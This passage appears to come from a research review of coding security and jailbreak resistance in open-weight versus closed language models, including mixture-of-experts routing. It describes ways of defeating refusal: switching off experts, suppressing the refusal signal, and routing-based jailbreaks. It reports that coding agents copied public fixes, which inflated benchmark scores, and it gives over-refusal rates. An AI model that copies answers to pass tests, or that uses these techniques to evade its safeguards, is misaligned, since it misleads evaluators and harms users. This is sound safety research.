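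An earlier study by Cannavale and colleagues, also on CWEval, found that GPT and Claude narrowed the gap significantly and Llama did not. Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute the contrast with their results mainly to the choice of models, since Llama was the only open-weight family in that study. The explanation is convincing, because one company's models can't represent all open-weight models.

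Results on individual weaknesses mostly don't separate open-weight from closed models either. Nearly all the models failed on log injection and HTTP response splitting, in which an attacker inserts line breaks into a log file or a web server's reply. On cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code on another visitor's page, the share of vulnerable code fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship and dropped sharply for DeepSeek's and MiniMax's, but stayed at the maximum for the Qwen models. The exception is checking digital signatures, where every closed family improved and no open-weight family made a comparable gain. Among the newest models, however, the three with the highest rates of integer overflow, an arithmetic error, are all closed.

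The study also allows a small test of the MoE design. The newest Qwen flagship is an MoE model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, and its smaller counterpart is a dense model with 27 billion. Their gaps differ by 0.4 points, and the reported significance implies a margin of error of about 3 points. The two models also differ greatly in total size, so the effects of size and architecture could be cancelling each other out. But the comparison gives no reason to think that MoE models write less secure code.

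These results have limits. Several weaknesses are tested by only one or two tasks, and the tasks involve completing a single function, which is easier than changing a large program. CWEval is older than most of the models, so its tasks may have been in their training data. The open-weight models mostly ran at reduced precision, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran without reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran with it. The panel includes no Claude model and predates Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4 and Gemini 4 Argon.

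### Adding features to real software

SusVibes, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, tests coding agents on 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the researchers took the version of a project from just before a known vulnerability was repaired and removed the whole affected feature. The agent has to write the feature again from a description that doesn't mention the risk. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions average about 175.

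In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks a visitor's password in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Its function worked, but returned immediately for accounts without a usable password instead of running a dummy check. An attacker who measures response times could use the difference to find out which usernames exist. Functional tests don't catch this because the function always returns the correct result.

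Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three agent frameworks, software that lets a model read files, run tests and revise its work. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved, followed by the secure-pass rate.

| Model | Type | SWE-agent | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | closed | 57.0 / 11.8 | 53.2 / 11.8 | 41.4 / 5.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 37.1 / 12.9 | 50.5 / 10.8 | 34.9 / 6.5 |
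| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 18.3 / 6.5 | 19.9 / 8.1 | 12.9 / 3.8 |
| Kimi K2 | open-weight MoE | 21.5 / 5.4 | 36.0 / 9.1 | 40.3 / 8.6 |

In the SWE-agent framework, Claude 4 Sonnet's secure-pass rate was more than twice Kimi K2's, because Claude solved far more tasks. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own framework, Kimi K2 had the higher rate, with 16 secure solutions to Claude's 11. An evaluator who used only one framework would have reported a clear winner, but the winner would have depended on the framework.

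To separate security from ability, Zhao and colleagues compared the models on tasks that all four had solved. The share of secure solutions was 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.0% for Kimi K2 and 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages come from few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 to 37 in each framework. The difference between Claude and Kimi K2 is about one task per framework, which is too small to show that Kimi K2 writes safer code, but the result doesn't support the opposite claim either.

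Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* uses the SusVibes tasks to rank newer commercial agents. The best entry, the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5, solved 84.9% of the tasks and had a secure-pass rate of 24.0%. OpenAI's Codex agent, also with GPT-5.5, solved only 62.6% but had a secure-pass rate of 22.4%. Cursor had the higher secure-pass rate even though a larger share of its working solutions were vulnerable (72%, compared with 64% for Codex). The top seven entries all use closed models, so they don't show how current open-weight models compare.

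Endor Labs sells security tools for AI coding assistants, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But its tasks come from university researchers, whose own results show the same pattern.

The league also exposed a serious flaw in this kind of test. The fixes are public, and Endor Labs found that agents were retrieving them instead of working out their own. In some cases this had inflated the results up to 42 times, so Endor Labs added checks to catch it.

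### Whole applications and static tests

In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the complete server side of a small web application. The benchmark combines 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, and it attacks the finished applications to test their security. According to the *BaxBench* website, the best model had a secure-pass rate of 38%, meaning that 38% of its solutions were both correct and not found vulnerable. Across the models, about half of the working applications were vulnerable. The paper tests 11 models, including two open-weight MoE models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher secure-pass rate than OpenAI's closed o1.

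Published tasks become less useful once developers have trained new models on them. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a method that uses a language model to write new scenarios, tests and attacks, and that more than doubled the size of the benchmark. The generated tests agreed closely with the expert-written tests in the original.

The code-security score from aiXamine covers more models but is harder to interpret. It averages two sets of tests, SecCodePLT and the third version of CyberSecEval. The original CyberSecEval didn't check whether the code worked, so it would be unwise to treat the combined score as a secure-pass rate. The table gives some of the scores; higher is better.

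| Model | Type | Code security |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | open-weight MoE | 80.1 |
| GPT-5 | closed | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open-weight MoE | 77.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | open-weight MoE | 76.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight dense | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | open-weight dense | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 | closed | 74.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | open-weight MoE | 74.1 |
| Claude-4.5 | closed | 70.3 |
| Grok 4 | closed | 69.7 |
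| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight dense | 68.4 |

Among the 20 models with the highest overall scores, DeepSeek-R1 beats every closed model except GPT-5. The MoE version of Gemma 4 scores 1.1 points higher than the dense version, while the larger Qwen3.5 MoE model scores 0.9 points lower than its dense counterpart, so the architecture again makes no consistent difference.

The CWEval study, SusVibes and the BaxBench paper do not include Mixtral, so they do not show whether its code is more or less secure than that of the closed models of its time.

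### Coding ability or openness

A model that is better at programming has a higher secure-pass rate almost automatically, since a program has to work before it can count as secure. On CWEval, the newest flagship model in every family had a higher secure-pass rate than the oldest. A strong closed model will therefore usually have a higher secure-pass rate than a weaker open-weight one, even if working code from both is equally likely to be insecure.

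The share of solutions that are vulnerable is a better measure of how securely a model writes code, and it is only loosely related to ability. Claude 4 Sonnet solved the most SusVibes tasks but had the smallest share of secure solutions on the tasks the models had in common. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the fewest and had the largest secure share. In the SWE-agent framework, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a somewhat larger secure share, but its secure share was smaller when averaged over all three frameworks.

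aiXamine gives more support to the idea that security comes with general ability. Across its models, the code-security score has a correlation of 0.73 with the hallucination score, which measures how well a model keeps to facts. The two scores therefore share about half of their variation. Deniz and colleagues take this as a sign that improvements in core abilities raise both. But the hallucination score doesn't measure programming, and part of the code-security score may reward avoiding dangerous patterns without checking that the program works.

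Equally open models of nearly equal ability can also differ in security. DeepSeek released V4 Pro and its smaller version, V4 Flash, together, and both are open-weight MoE models. With a single attempt, V4 Flash solved almost as many CWEval tasks as V4 Pro, but its gap was 5.9 points wider. Size alone doesn't explain such differences. DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 both have 671 billion parameters, yet with 50 attempts V3.2's gap was 11.4 points narrower.

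So a gap in secure-pass rates can largely reflect ability, but differences in the vulnerable share don't closely track ability or openness. The developer's training is the most likely remaining cause, although none of these studies varied training alone.

### Security instructions in the prompt

Asking for secure code helps less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude 4 Sonnet with three kinds of prompt in the SWE-agent framework. The first, used for all their main results, included a general reminder to consider security. In the second, the agent first chose which risks seemed relevant from a list of weakness types. In the third, the researchers told the agent what weakness the task was about, which no ordinary user could do.

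| Prompt | Tasks solved | Secure-pass rate | Vulnerable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Agent names the risks itself | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Researchers name the risk | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

Even when the agent was told the weakness, the number of tasks it solved both correctly and securely rose only from 22 to 28 out of 186, and nearly three quarters of the working solutions remained vulnerable. When the agent had to name the risks itself, it solved 13 fewer tasks. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been both correct and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent concentrates on security and overlooks functional requirements. The agent also named about seven weakness types per task, although the average task has only one, and still often missed the right one.

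*BaxBench* also uses three prompts: one without a security reminder, one with a general reminder, and one that names the specific vulnerabilities to avoid. It likewise reports that security requirements somewhat reduced correctness. A comparison of an open-weight and a closed model should give both the same security instructions and report the share of tasks solved under each instruction. Otherwise, a model that became more cautious and less useful will appear to write better code.

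The code already in the prompt may affect security more than the instructions do. In one CWEval task, the program reads settings from a YAML file. The Python version imports a loader that can execute commands hidden in the file, and most models used it. About one program in five called the safe loader instead, and all of those were secure. In JavaScript, where the usual loader is safe by default, no working program had the flaw.

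The available libraries also affect how secure the generated code is. When programs had to check a signed login token, 73% of the working programs in Go accepted tokens they should have rejected, but only 4% of those in Python did. The Python library does not decode a token unless the programmer names the signature method, so the models named it. A team can take advantage of this by providing its own safe functions for the model to use in the code it writes.

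### Political context and DeepSeek-R1

Irrelevant context can also affect the code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1. CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security and varied only the system prompt for each, which told the model whom it was working for. It tried 121 such descriptions, some involving subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, and sent every combination of task and description five times, for 30,250 requests per model. CrowdStrike used the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service cannot explain the results.

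Without added context, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, which is a relative increase equal to about eight percentage points. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the complete program in its reasoning.

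The Tibet figure alone is modest evidence. Each system prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable ones. If the 19% also comes from 250 programs and the programs are independent, chance would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. But with 120 comparisons against the same baseline, about six would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and CrowdStrike chose this one as its example. It publishes neither the significance levels nor any correction for the number of comparisons. Several related subjects shifted the results in the same direction, which is better evidence than the single figure.

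CrowdStrike also didn't run the programs, but had a language model rate each one from 1 to 5. A person checked 85 of the ratings and agreed with the model in 91% of cases on whether the code was vulnerable. The 9% disagreement would matter less if it were the same for all prompts, but CrowdStrike doesn't report it separately for programs with and without the political context. A grader might judge code more harshly if the program mentions a persecuted group.

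CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training the model to follow the party's values may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this is a guess, and testing it would require access to DeepSeek's training process.

The effect doesn't seem to depend on the MoE design. DeepSeek trained a smaller, dense model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and the resulting model showed the same tendencies, often more strongly. This suggests these tendencies can pass between models through training data. CrowdStrike published figures for two Western open-weight models but for no closed model, so the study can't show whether closed models react to sensitive subjects of their own. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and its successors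 may behave differently.

### Checks on a team's own code

Public benchmarks can narrow the choice of model, but a team needs results for its own programming language, libraries and instructions. In the CWEval study, 27 of 32 models had a higher share of vulnerable code in C than in any other main language, so a model with a good average may still write insecure C. CrowdStrike advises testing an assistant in the environment where it will work. That environment includes the exact system prompt, since a description of the customer was enough to change DeepSeek-R1's results.

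A team can also use the SusVibes method on a private project. It chooses a vulnerability it has already fixed, restores the code from before the fix, removes the affected feature and asks the model to write it again. The tests from the fix then show whether the new code has the same flaw. The model must not be able to see the project's later history, or it may copy the fix.

For every task, the team should record whether the first program works and whether it passes the security tests, and keep separate results for each type of weakness. Small samples give only rough estimates: if half of 40 working programs are vulnerable, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out that the model's working code is nearly always secure, but not to choose between two similar models. Scanning the programs that passed and having someone read a sample of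 them will catch some flaws that the tests don't cover. Code that writes logs or web headers needs a human reader whichever model wrote it, because nearly all models get it wrong.

The team should repeat the tests whenever the model changes, including when the team switches to a cheaper version. Upgrades usually improve security, but in the CWEval study, OpenAI's newest small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote less secure code than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 most troublesome weaknesses. Providers can change or retire hosted models, so a team that uses one should keep its test tasks ready to run at short notice.

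## Testing whether the mixture-of-experts design weakens refusal

Some researchers argue that MoE models are easier to jailbreak because of their architecture. The argument goes like this:

1. A small number of experts do most of the work of refusing harmful requests.
2. The router chooses experts afresh for every token, so an unusually worded request can miss them.
3. An MoE model is therefore easier to jailbreak by prompt than a dense model, which has no experts to miss.

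Each step of this argument could be wrong independently of the others. Refusal might depend on a few experts that nearly every prompt reaches, or jailbreaks might change the routing but succeed for another reason. Even if prompts can be written to avoid the experts that refusal depends on, dense models may have an equally serious weakness.

### Switching off a few experts

In *SAFEX*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for experts tied to refusal in four open-weight MoE models. They collected plainly worded harmful requests, jailbroken versions of the same requests, and harmless requests, and counted how often the router chose each expert. Because these counts depend on which requests are in the set, they drew several random samples and kept only the experts that were among the most frequently chosen in every sample.

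They then compared the lists. Experts that were often active for both plain and jailbroken requests formed the detection group, on the reasoning that both kinds of request have harmful content. Those often active only for plain requests formed the control group, since the models usually refuse plain requests and often answer jailbroken ones.

To check the detection group, Lai and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each expert's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. These classifiers did better than ones trained on five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions. To check the control group, they switched its experts off and measured how often the model still refused plain harmful requests.

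| Model | Routed experts | Switched off | Refusal before | Refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 1,440 | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 1,728 | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 256 | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

A 22-point drop is large for the loss of 0.2% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts. But roughly three quarters of the refusals remained in all four models, so other parts of each model must also be able to produce refusals.

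The drop might also have little to do with safety, because switching off any busy expert could damage a model, and a damaged model might refuse less. The masking results include only refusal rates, with no comparison against randomly chosen experts and no check on the models' other abilities. A partial control shows that the choice of experts does matter. When Lai and colleagues skipped the repeated sampling, they got a different set of 15 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and switching those off cut refusals by only 7 points.

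The label "control" is still less certain than it sounds, because the definition doesn't take the harmless requests into account. An expert that handles any short, plainly worded request would qualify, even if it had nothing to do with refusing. Lai and colleagues observe that harmless requests activate much the same experts as plain harmful ones.

Other researchers have built attacks that disable safety-related experts while a model is running. These attacks require access to the model's internals, so they don't show that the model is vulnerable to prompts alone.

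### A weaker pattern in Mixtral

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, a course project by Siddiky at the University of Hawaiʻi, instead concludes that safety-related routing in Mixtral is subtle and spread over many experts and layers. Siddiky compared the model's routing on ten harmless and ten harmful prompts. Of the 256 experts, 216 were used to a similar extent for both groups, 22 were used clearly more for the harmless prompts and 18 for the harmful ones. On a second measure, which estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to each expert's router weights, only 11 experts differed clearly between the groups.

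Ten prompts per group are very few. If several of the harmful prompts happened to be about chemistry or computers, some of the 40 experts with a preference might reflect the subject rather than the harmfulness. Splitting the harmless prompts in half and comparing the halves in the same way would show how many experts differ by chance.

Siddiky also switched off the five Mixtral experts that most favoured harmless prompts, then tested the model on 100 harmful prompts. Refusals fell from 24 to 14. Eighteen answers changed from refusal to compliance and eight changed the other way. If the experts made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 8% of the time. When Siddiky picked the five experts by the second measure, refusals fell from 34 to 22. Fifteen answers changed to compliance and three changed to refusal, and a split at least that uneven would happen by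 chance less than 1% of the time.

The result is suggestive at best. With no experts switched off, Mixtral refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the effect in the first experiment. Siddiky, like Lai and colleagues, reports no comparison with randomly chosen experts.

### Refusal signals in dense and MoE models

Dense models also have a compact refusal mechanism. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests produce consistently different internal activity in these models, and that the difference lies along a single direction. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) reports that suppressing the signal while a model ran gave attack success rates above 75%. If a compact refusal mechanism makes MoE models weak, it presumably makes dense models weak too.

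Marbut and colleagues applied the method to three MoE models: GPT-oss-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE, a small research model. Suppressing the signal in a whole layer raised attack success rates (ASRs) from 0–64% to 66–94%, depending on the model and the system prompt. Without the intervention, OLMoE was the least resistant to attack.

The researchers then used the signal from only one expert at a time. When they could choose an expert from any layer, it achieved 78% of the full effect on average. When they were limited to the place where the whole-layer method worked best, a single expert achieved only 54%.

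So one expert can carry much of the refusal signal, as the argument for concentration requires. Some of the signal bypasses the experts, because each layer also passes on the output of its attention block, which both MoE and dense models have. This part seems to grow when the system prompt contains safety instructions. At the fixed location, interventions on the experts recovered 76% of the full effect without a system prompt and 46% with one.

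Marbut and colleagues suggest that the experts hold the refusal behaviour learned in training, while attention handles refusals that follow from instructions in the prompt. They haven't tested this directly. If they are right, a jailbreak that changes which experts the router picks can't bypass the second mechanism, since every token still goes through attention.

They also checked whether the experts that the router favours for harmful prompts carry the refusal signal. Interventions based on those experts worked better than interventions based on random ones in GPT-oss-20B, but not in Mixtral or OLMoE. With one of the system prompts, interventions based on random experts in Mixtral gave an average ASR of 21%, compared with 4% for the supposed safety experts. Counting how often the router selects each expert is evidently an unreliable way to find the ones that matter for refusal.

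### Expert size or method

Expert size might explain why one study found refusal concentrated and another found it spread out. Mixtral has eight large experts per layer, while Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 small ones. A small expert can specialise in a narrow kind of text. Each of Mixtral's experts handles a far larger share of the text, so any special role in refusing would be mixed with many other functions.

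The routing counts give some support to this. Marbut and colleagues found a few experts that stood out on harmful prompts in GPT-oss-20B, which has 32 experts per layer, and in OLMoE, which has 64. Mixtral's pattern was more mixed.

But expert size can't explain the disagreement about refusal itself. Lai and colleagues included Mixtral, and switching off two of its experts cut refusals by 19.6 percentage points, close to the drop in the models with many small experts. This removed 28% of Mixtral's refusals, which is not far from the 42% and 35% that Siddiky removed. The two papers differ in whether they emphasise the refusals that disappeared or those that remained.

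Results also depend on how researchers count experts. Marbut and colleagues first counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, and a few experts in GPT-oss-20B seemed to dominate. But the model uses four experts per token and weights them almost equally. When the researchers counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared.

The choice of experts to switch off is a more serious problem. Lai and colleagues chose experts that were highly active on plain harmful requests, while Siddiky chose experts that were more active on harmless ones. Refusals fell in both cases. Both methods may have found experts that help produce refusals, or refusals may fall whenever a few highly active experts are switched off. Repeating both procedures on the same models, with randomly chosen but equally active experts as a control, would help decide between these explanations.

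### Whether jailbreaks work by changing the route

Lai and colleagues found that the most used experts change when a harmful request comes with a jailbreak. They take this as a sign that the jailbreak routes the request away from the experts that would produce a refusal. However, a jailbreak also changes the request's wording, its length and often its apparent subject, any of which could change the routing.

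*RASET* (2026) includes a test of whether routing depends more on a request's subject or on refusal. The researchers took harmless coding and translation tasks and added a fixed prefix that made the model respond in the style of a refusal. Routing stayed much the same with and without the prefix, but changed substantially between coding and translation tasks, even when both had the prefix. The router therefore seems to respond more to what a request is about than to whether the model is refusing it.

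The tasks were harmless, so these refusals may differ from real ones. Still, a jailbreak that wraps a request in a story would change the routing just because the text is a story. A better test of the rerouting explanation would compare successful and failed jailbreaks of the same style. The explanation would be much stronger if the successful ones activated the control experts less often.

The evidence that routing can affect safety is better for models that have had extra safety training. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all of OLMoE's parameters to make it refuse jailbroken requests. They then ran the same prompts through the trained model but forced it to use the experts the original model had selected. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses under three published jailbreaks.

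| Jailbreak | Original model | After safety training | After training, with the old routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47 | 99 | 61 |
| DeepInception | 10 | 100 | 54 |
| Persuasion | 24 | 100 | 55 |

With the original model's routing restored, the trained model lost between half and three quarters of its safety improvement. Liang and colleagues call this an alignment shortcut. Training can teach the router to send harmful requests to experts that already refuse, while changing little in the experts that would have answered them. The model remained safer than the original even with the old routing, so some of the experts must have changed as well.

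The researchers set the routing themselves in that experiment, which someone who can only write prompts can't do. They therefore also tried an attack that searches for wording to steer the model away from particular experts. It succeeded in 85% of cases against the original OLMoE and 60% after the ordinary safety training. The search needs access to the model's internals, so it is a realistic threat to a downloaded model but not to a closed one.

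These results make it plausible that a prompt can exploit routing. But OLMoE is small and already had weak safeguards, and the experiment didn't include a dense model. Dense models can also learn shallow refusal habits that an unusual prompt defeats, so finding a shortcut in MoE models doesn't show that they are easier to jailbreak than dense models.

### Dense and MoE models from the same developer

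A direct way to test whether the MoE design weakens refusal is to send the same jailbreaks to a dense model and an MoE model from the same developer and generation. The first row of the table gives refusal rates that Lai and colleagues measured under jailbreak. The other rows give jailbreak robustness scores out of 100 from aiXamine, the test platform of Deniz and colleagues.

| Family | Dense model | MoE model | Dense result | MoE result |
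|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 32B | 30B-A3B | 64.8% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 35B-A3B | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 27B | 122B-A10B | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 31B | 26B-A4B | 73.6 | 72.7 |

The Qwen3 pair is the best evidence that the MoE design weakens refusal. Without a jailbreak, the dense model refused 92.6% of requests and the MoE model 93.6%. Under jailbreak, the dense model's refusal rate fell by 27.8 points and the MoE model's by 48.4. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each model was tested on 500 requests. With a sample that size, a gap of about 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance.

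The extra loss in the MoE model, 20.6 points, is close to the 22 points it lost when Lai and colleagues switched off its 12 control experts. This could support the argument, since it fits the idea that the jailbreaks did the same damage by bypassing those experts. But the match comes from a single pair of models, and nobody has shown that the two interventions affected the same requests.

The Qwen3 models also differ in ways other than architecture. The MoE model uses about 3.3 billion parameters for each token and the dense one about 32 billion, so the dense model does roughly ten times as much computation per token. It may recognise a disguised request more often simply because it is more capable. Lai and colleagues also do not establish that the two models had the same safety training.

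In the newer families, the dense model is again ahead in every pair, but by less than one point. The Qwen3.5 scores are so close to 100 that they leave little room for a difference, and Alibaba may have trained those models on similar attacks. The Gemma 4 scores leave more room, yet the MoE version scored almost the same as the dense one while using about an eighth as many parameters per token. If the MoE design regularly lowered jailbreak resistance by 20 points, some of that loss should be visible here. Other jailbreaks might still reveal it, since aiXamine and Lai and colleagues used different ones.

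Models with the same architecture also differ far more than these pairs do. On aiXamine's jailbreak tests, the MoE models GPT-oss-120B and DeepSeek-R1 score 40 points apart, and the dense models Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B score more than 50 points apart. Llama, an open-weight dense model, has the lowest score of the four.

A cleaner experiment would train the models from scratch on the same data, with the same safety training. It would need two dense models for every MoE model, because a dense model can't match an MoE model in both total and active parameters. One would match the MoE model's total parameter count, and the other would match the number of parameters it uses for each token. If the MoE model were worse at resisting jailbreaks than even the smaller dense model, its design would be the likely cause. If it fell between the two, the amount of computation per token could explain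 the result just as well.

### The comparison of DeepSeek with GPT

Wu, Li and Ni (2025), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, ran seven types of attack on five DeepSeek models and compared the results with published scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Human-written jailbreaks succeeded on 31% to 41% of requests to the DeepSeek models but only 2.6% of those to GPT-4 Turbo. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to DeepSeek's MoE design, suggesting that its router often sends such prompts to experts with too little safety training, while GPT-4's dense design applies its safeguards more evenly.

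They didn't measure the routing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether GPT-4 is dense, but Wu and colleagues call it dense without citing a source. Marbut and colleagues include it in a list of MoE models and cite its technical report, but that classification is no better supported.

A more basic problem is that the five models are smaller "distilled" models, not DeepSeek-R1 itself. DeepSeek made them by training existing Llama and Qwen models on R1's answers. Deniz and colleagues, who studied distilled models of this kind, give Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B as the originals of two of them. Both are dense, and training them on another model's answers doesn't add a router or experts. MoE routing therefore doesn't explain why these models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-4.

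Wu and colleagues also credit the MoE design with an advantage. They report that one automated attack, TAP-T, often succeeded less than 1% of the time against the DeepSeek models, and suggest that routing makes such attacks harder to optimise. But the success rates in their table are 37% to 53%, so they may have misread fractions such as 0.53 as percentages. The table still shows the DeepSeek models to be somewhat more resistant than GPT-4, against which the attack succeeded 56% to 58% of the time, but it doesn't show the near-immunity that routing was meant to explain.

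The GPT scores also suggest that factors other than architecture affect jailbreak resistance. Jailbreaks written by people worked on 24.7% of requests to the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3.1% of requests to the November version. Wu and colleagues classify both versions as dense, so by their classification the improvement must have another cause.

### Safety training that takes routing into account

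If safety training can leave unsafe experts in place and merely send requests elsewhere, one remedy is to find those experts and retrain them. Liang and colleagues developed a method called RASA that does this. It starts with pairs of prompts that have the same harmful purpose: a plain request that the model refuses and a jailbroken version that it answers. For each expert $e$, the researchers calculate

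$$\Delta_e = P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{jailbroken}) - P(e \text{ active} \mid \text{plain})$$

An expert that is active for 30% of the jailbroken prompts and 10% of the plain ones has a difference of 0.2. RASA classes the experts with the largest differences as "safety-critical". These experts are more active when a jailbreak succeeds, so they are almost the opposite of Lai and colleagues' control experts, which are active when the model refuses.

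Training then alternates between two phases. In one, the router stays fixed and only the safety-critical experts learn to refuse the jailbroken prompts. The fixed router keeps training from succeeding by sending the prompts to other experts. In the other, the experts stay fixed and the router learns to route a jailbroken prompt more like its plain counterpart.

The table shows the results of training against three jailbreaks together. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmless responses to jailbroken requests, and the last gives the percentage of legitimate requests that the model refused.

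| Model | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47 | 10 | 24 | 17 |
| OLMoE, after RASA | 100 | 100 | 98 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, after RASA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 24 |

These are large gains, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely fell. However, Qwen3-30B-A3B refused nearly five times as many legitimate requests as before. Ordinary safety training caused far more of these refusals, with over-refusal rates of 50% to 97%. Both models can become highly resistant to these jailbreaks without any change to their architecture, so the MoE design doesn't make weak refusal inevitable.

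Restoring the original routing reduced OLMoE's share of harmless responses by 4 to 6 percentage points after RASA, compared with 38 to 46 points after ordinary training. Part of this difference arises because RASA changes the routing much less than ordinary training does, so restoring the old routing disturbs the model less. The attack that searches for wording to avoid particular experts is a more independent check. Its success rate fell to 12% after RASA, compared with 60% after ordinary training.

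Liang and colleagues also tested whether they had retrained the right experts, this time with a random control. Returning the safety-critical experts to their original state cut OLMoE's share of harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while returning the same number of random experts cut it only to 92%. This is good evidence that the improvement depends on particular experts. But the two studies differ greatly in what counts as a small group, since RASA retrains 10 to 15% of the experts in a layer and Lai and colleagues switched off 0.2% of those in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The control also doesn't show that the original model's refusals depended on the safety-critical experts, because those were the only experts RASA had retrained.

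Resistance to one jailbreak transferred poorly to others in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After training against FlipAttack alone, the model gave harmless responses to only 18% of requests that used Persuasion. After training against Persuasion alone, it gave none to requests that used FlipAttack. Training against all three jailbreaks worked better on new requests. OLMoE gave harmless responses to 87 to 99% of requests from a different test set, StrongREJECT, although these requests used the same three jailbreaks.

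RASA did less well against attacks spread over a conversation. In a fixed set of such attacks, OLMoE gave harmless responses in 68% of cases and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 76%. Against an adaptive attacker, a version of RASA designed for conversations raised the share of harmless responses from 20% to between 45% and 55%. Liang and colleagues confirmed that both the shortcut and the repair occur in Mixtral, but they lacked the computing power to test a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. RASA needs a model that already refuses the plain version of each request, so it can't supply refusal training that a developer left out.

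## Separating the effects of training, release date and hosted safeguards

The MoE design explains little of the safety gap between open-weight and closed models, so other differences must explain most of it. Comparing Kimi K2 with Claude Haiku 4.5 can't show which ones, because different companies trained the two models, released them at different times and used different safeguards. Comparing models with more in common tells us more about which differences matter.

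Averages over many models can also change considerably when a single model is removed. In the ForesightSafety Bench results of Tong and colleagues, the mean attack success rate of the nine open-weight models is 7.1 points higher than that of the nine closed ones. Leaving out DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale cuts the difference to 3.2 points. Also leaving out Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least resistant closed model, raises it to 6.5. Models from a single developer often differ from each other by far more than these amounts.

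| Developer | Models compared | ASR | What else differs, or may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2, V3.2-Speciale | 9.6%, 45.3% | Amount and order of reasoning and refusal training |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 | 18.0%, 0.7% | General training, release date |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 33.1%, 1.7% | General training, release date, hosted filters |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick | 4.3%, 30.5% | Dense or MoE design, size, general training, release date |
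| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Max | 8.8%, 11.1% | Open or closed weights, size, release date, hosted filters |

### Same developer, different training

In post-training, after a model has learned from its main body of text, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, reason through problems and refuse harmful requests. Comparing the two DeepSeek models comes closest to isolating the effect of this stage, since Tong and colleagues say that both have the same architecture and number of parameters. Under jailbreak, Speciale did worse in all six categories of harm, by between 28 points for misinformation and 42 points for privacy. This suggests that its refusal training is poor in general, not just on a few subjects.

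Tong and colleagues suspect that intensive reasoning training takes up capacity that a model needs for safety. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek gave Speciale less refusal training, or that later reasoning training partly undid it. The published scores are consistent with all three explanations. DeepSeek could test the capacity explanation by giving Speciale the same refusal training as V3.2. If Speciale then refused as well as V3.2 and still reasoned as well as before, the capacity explanation would be wrong.

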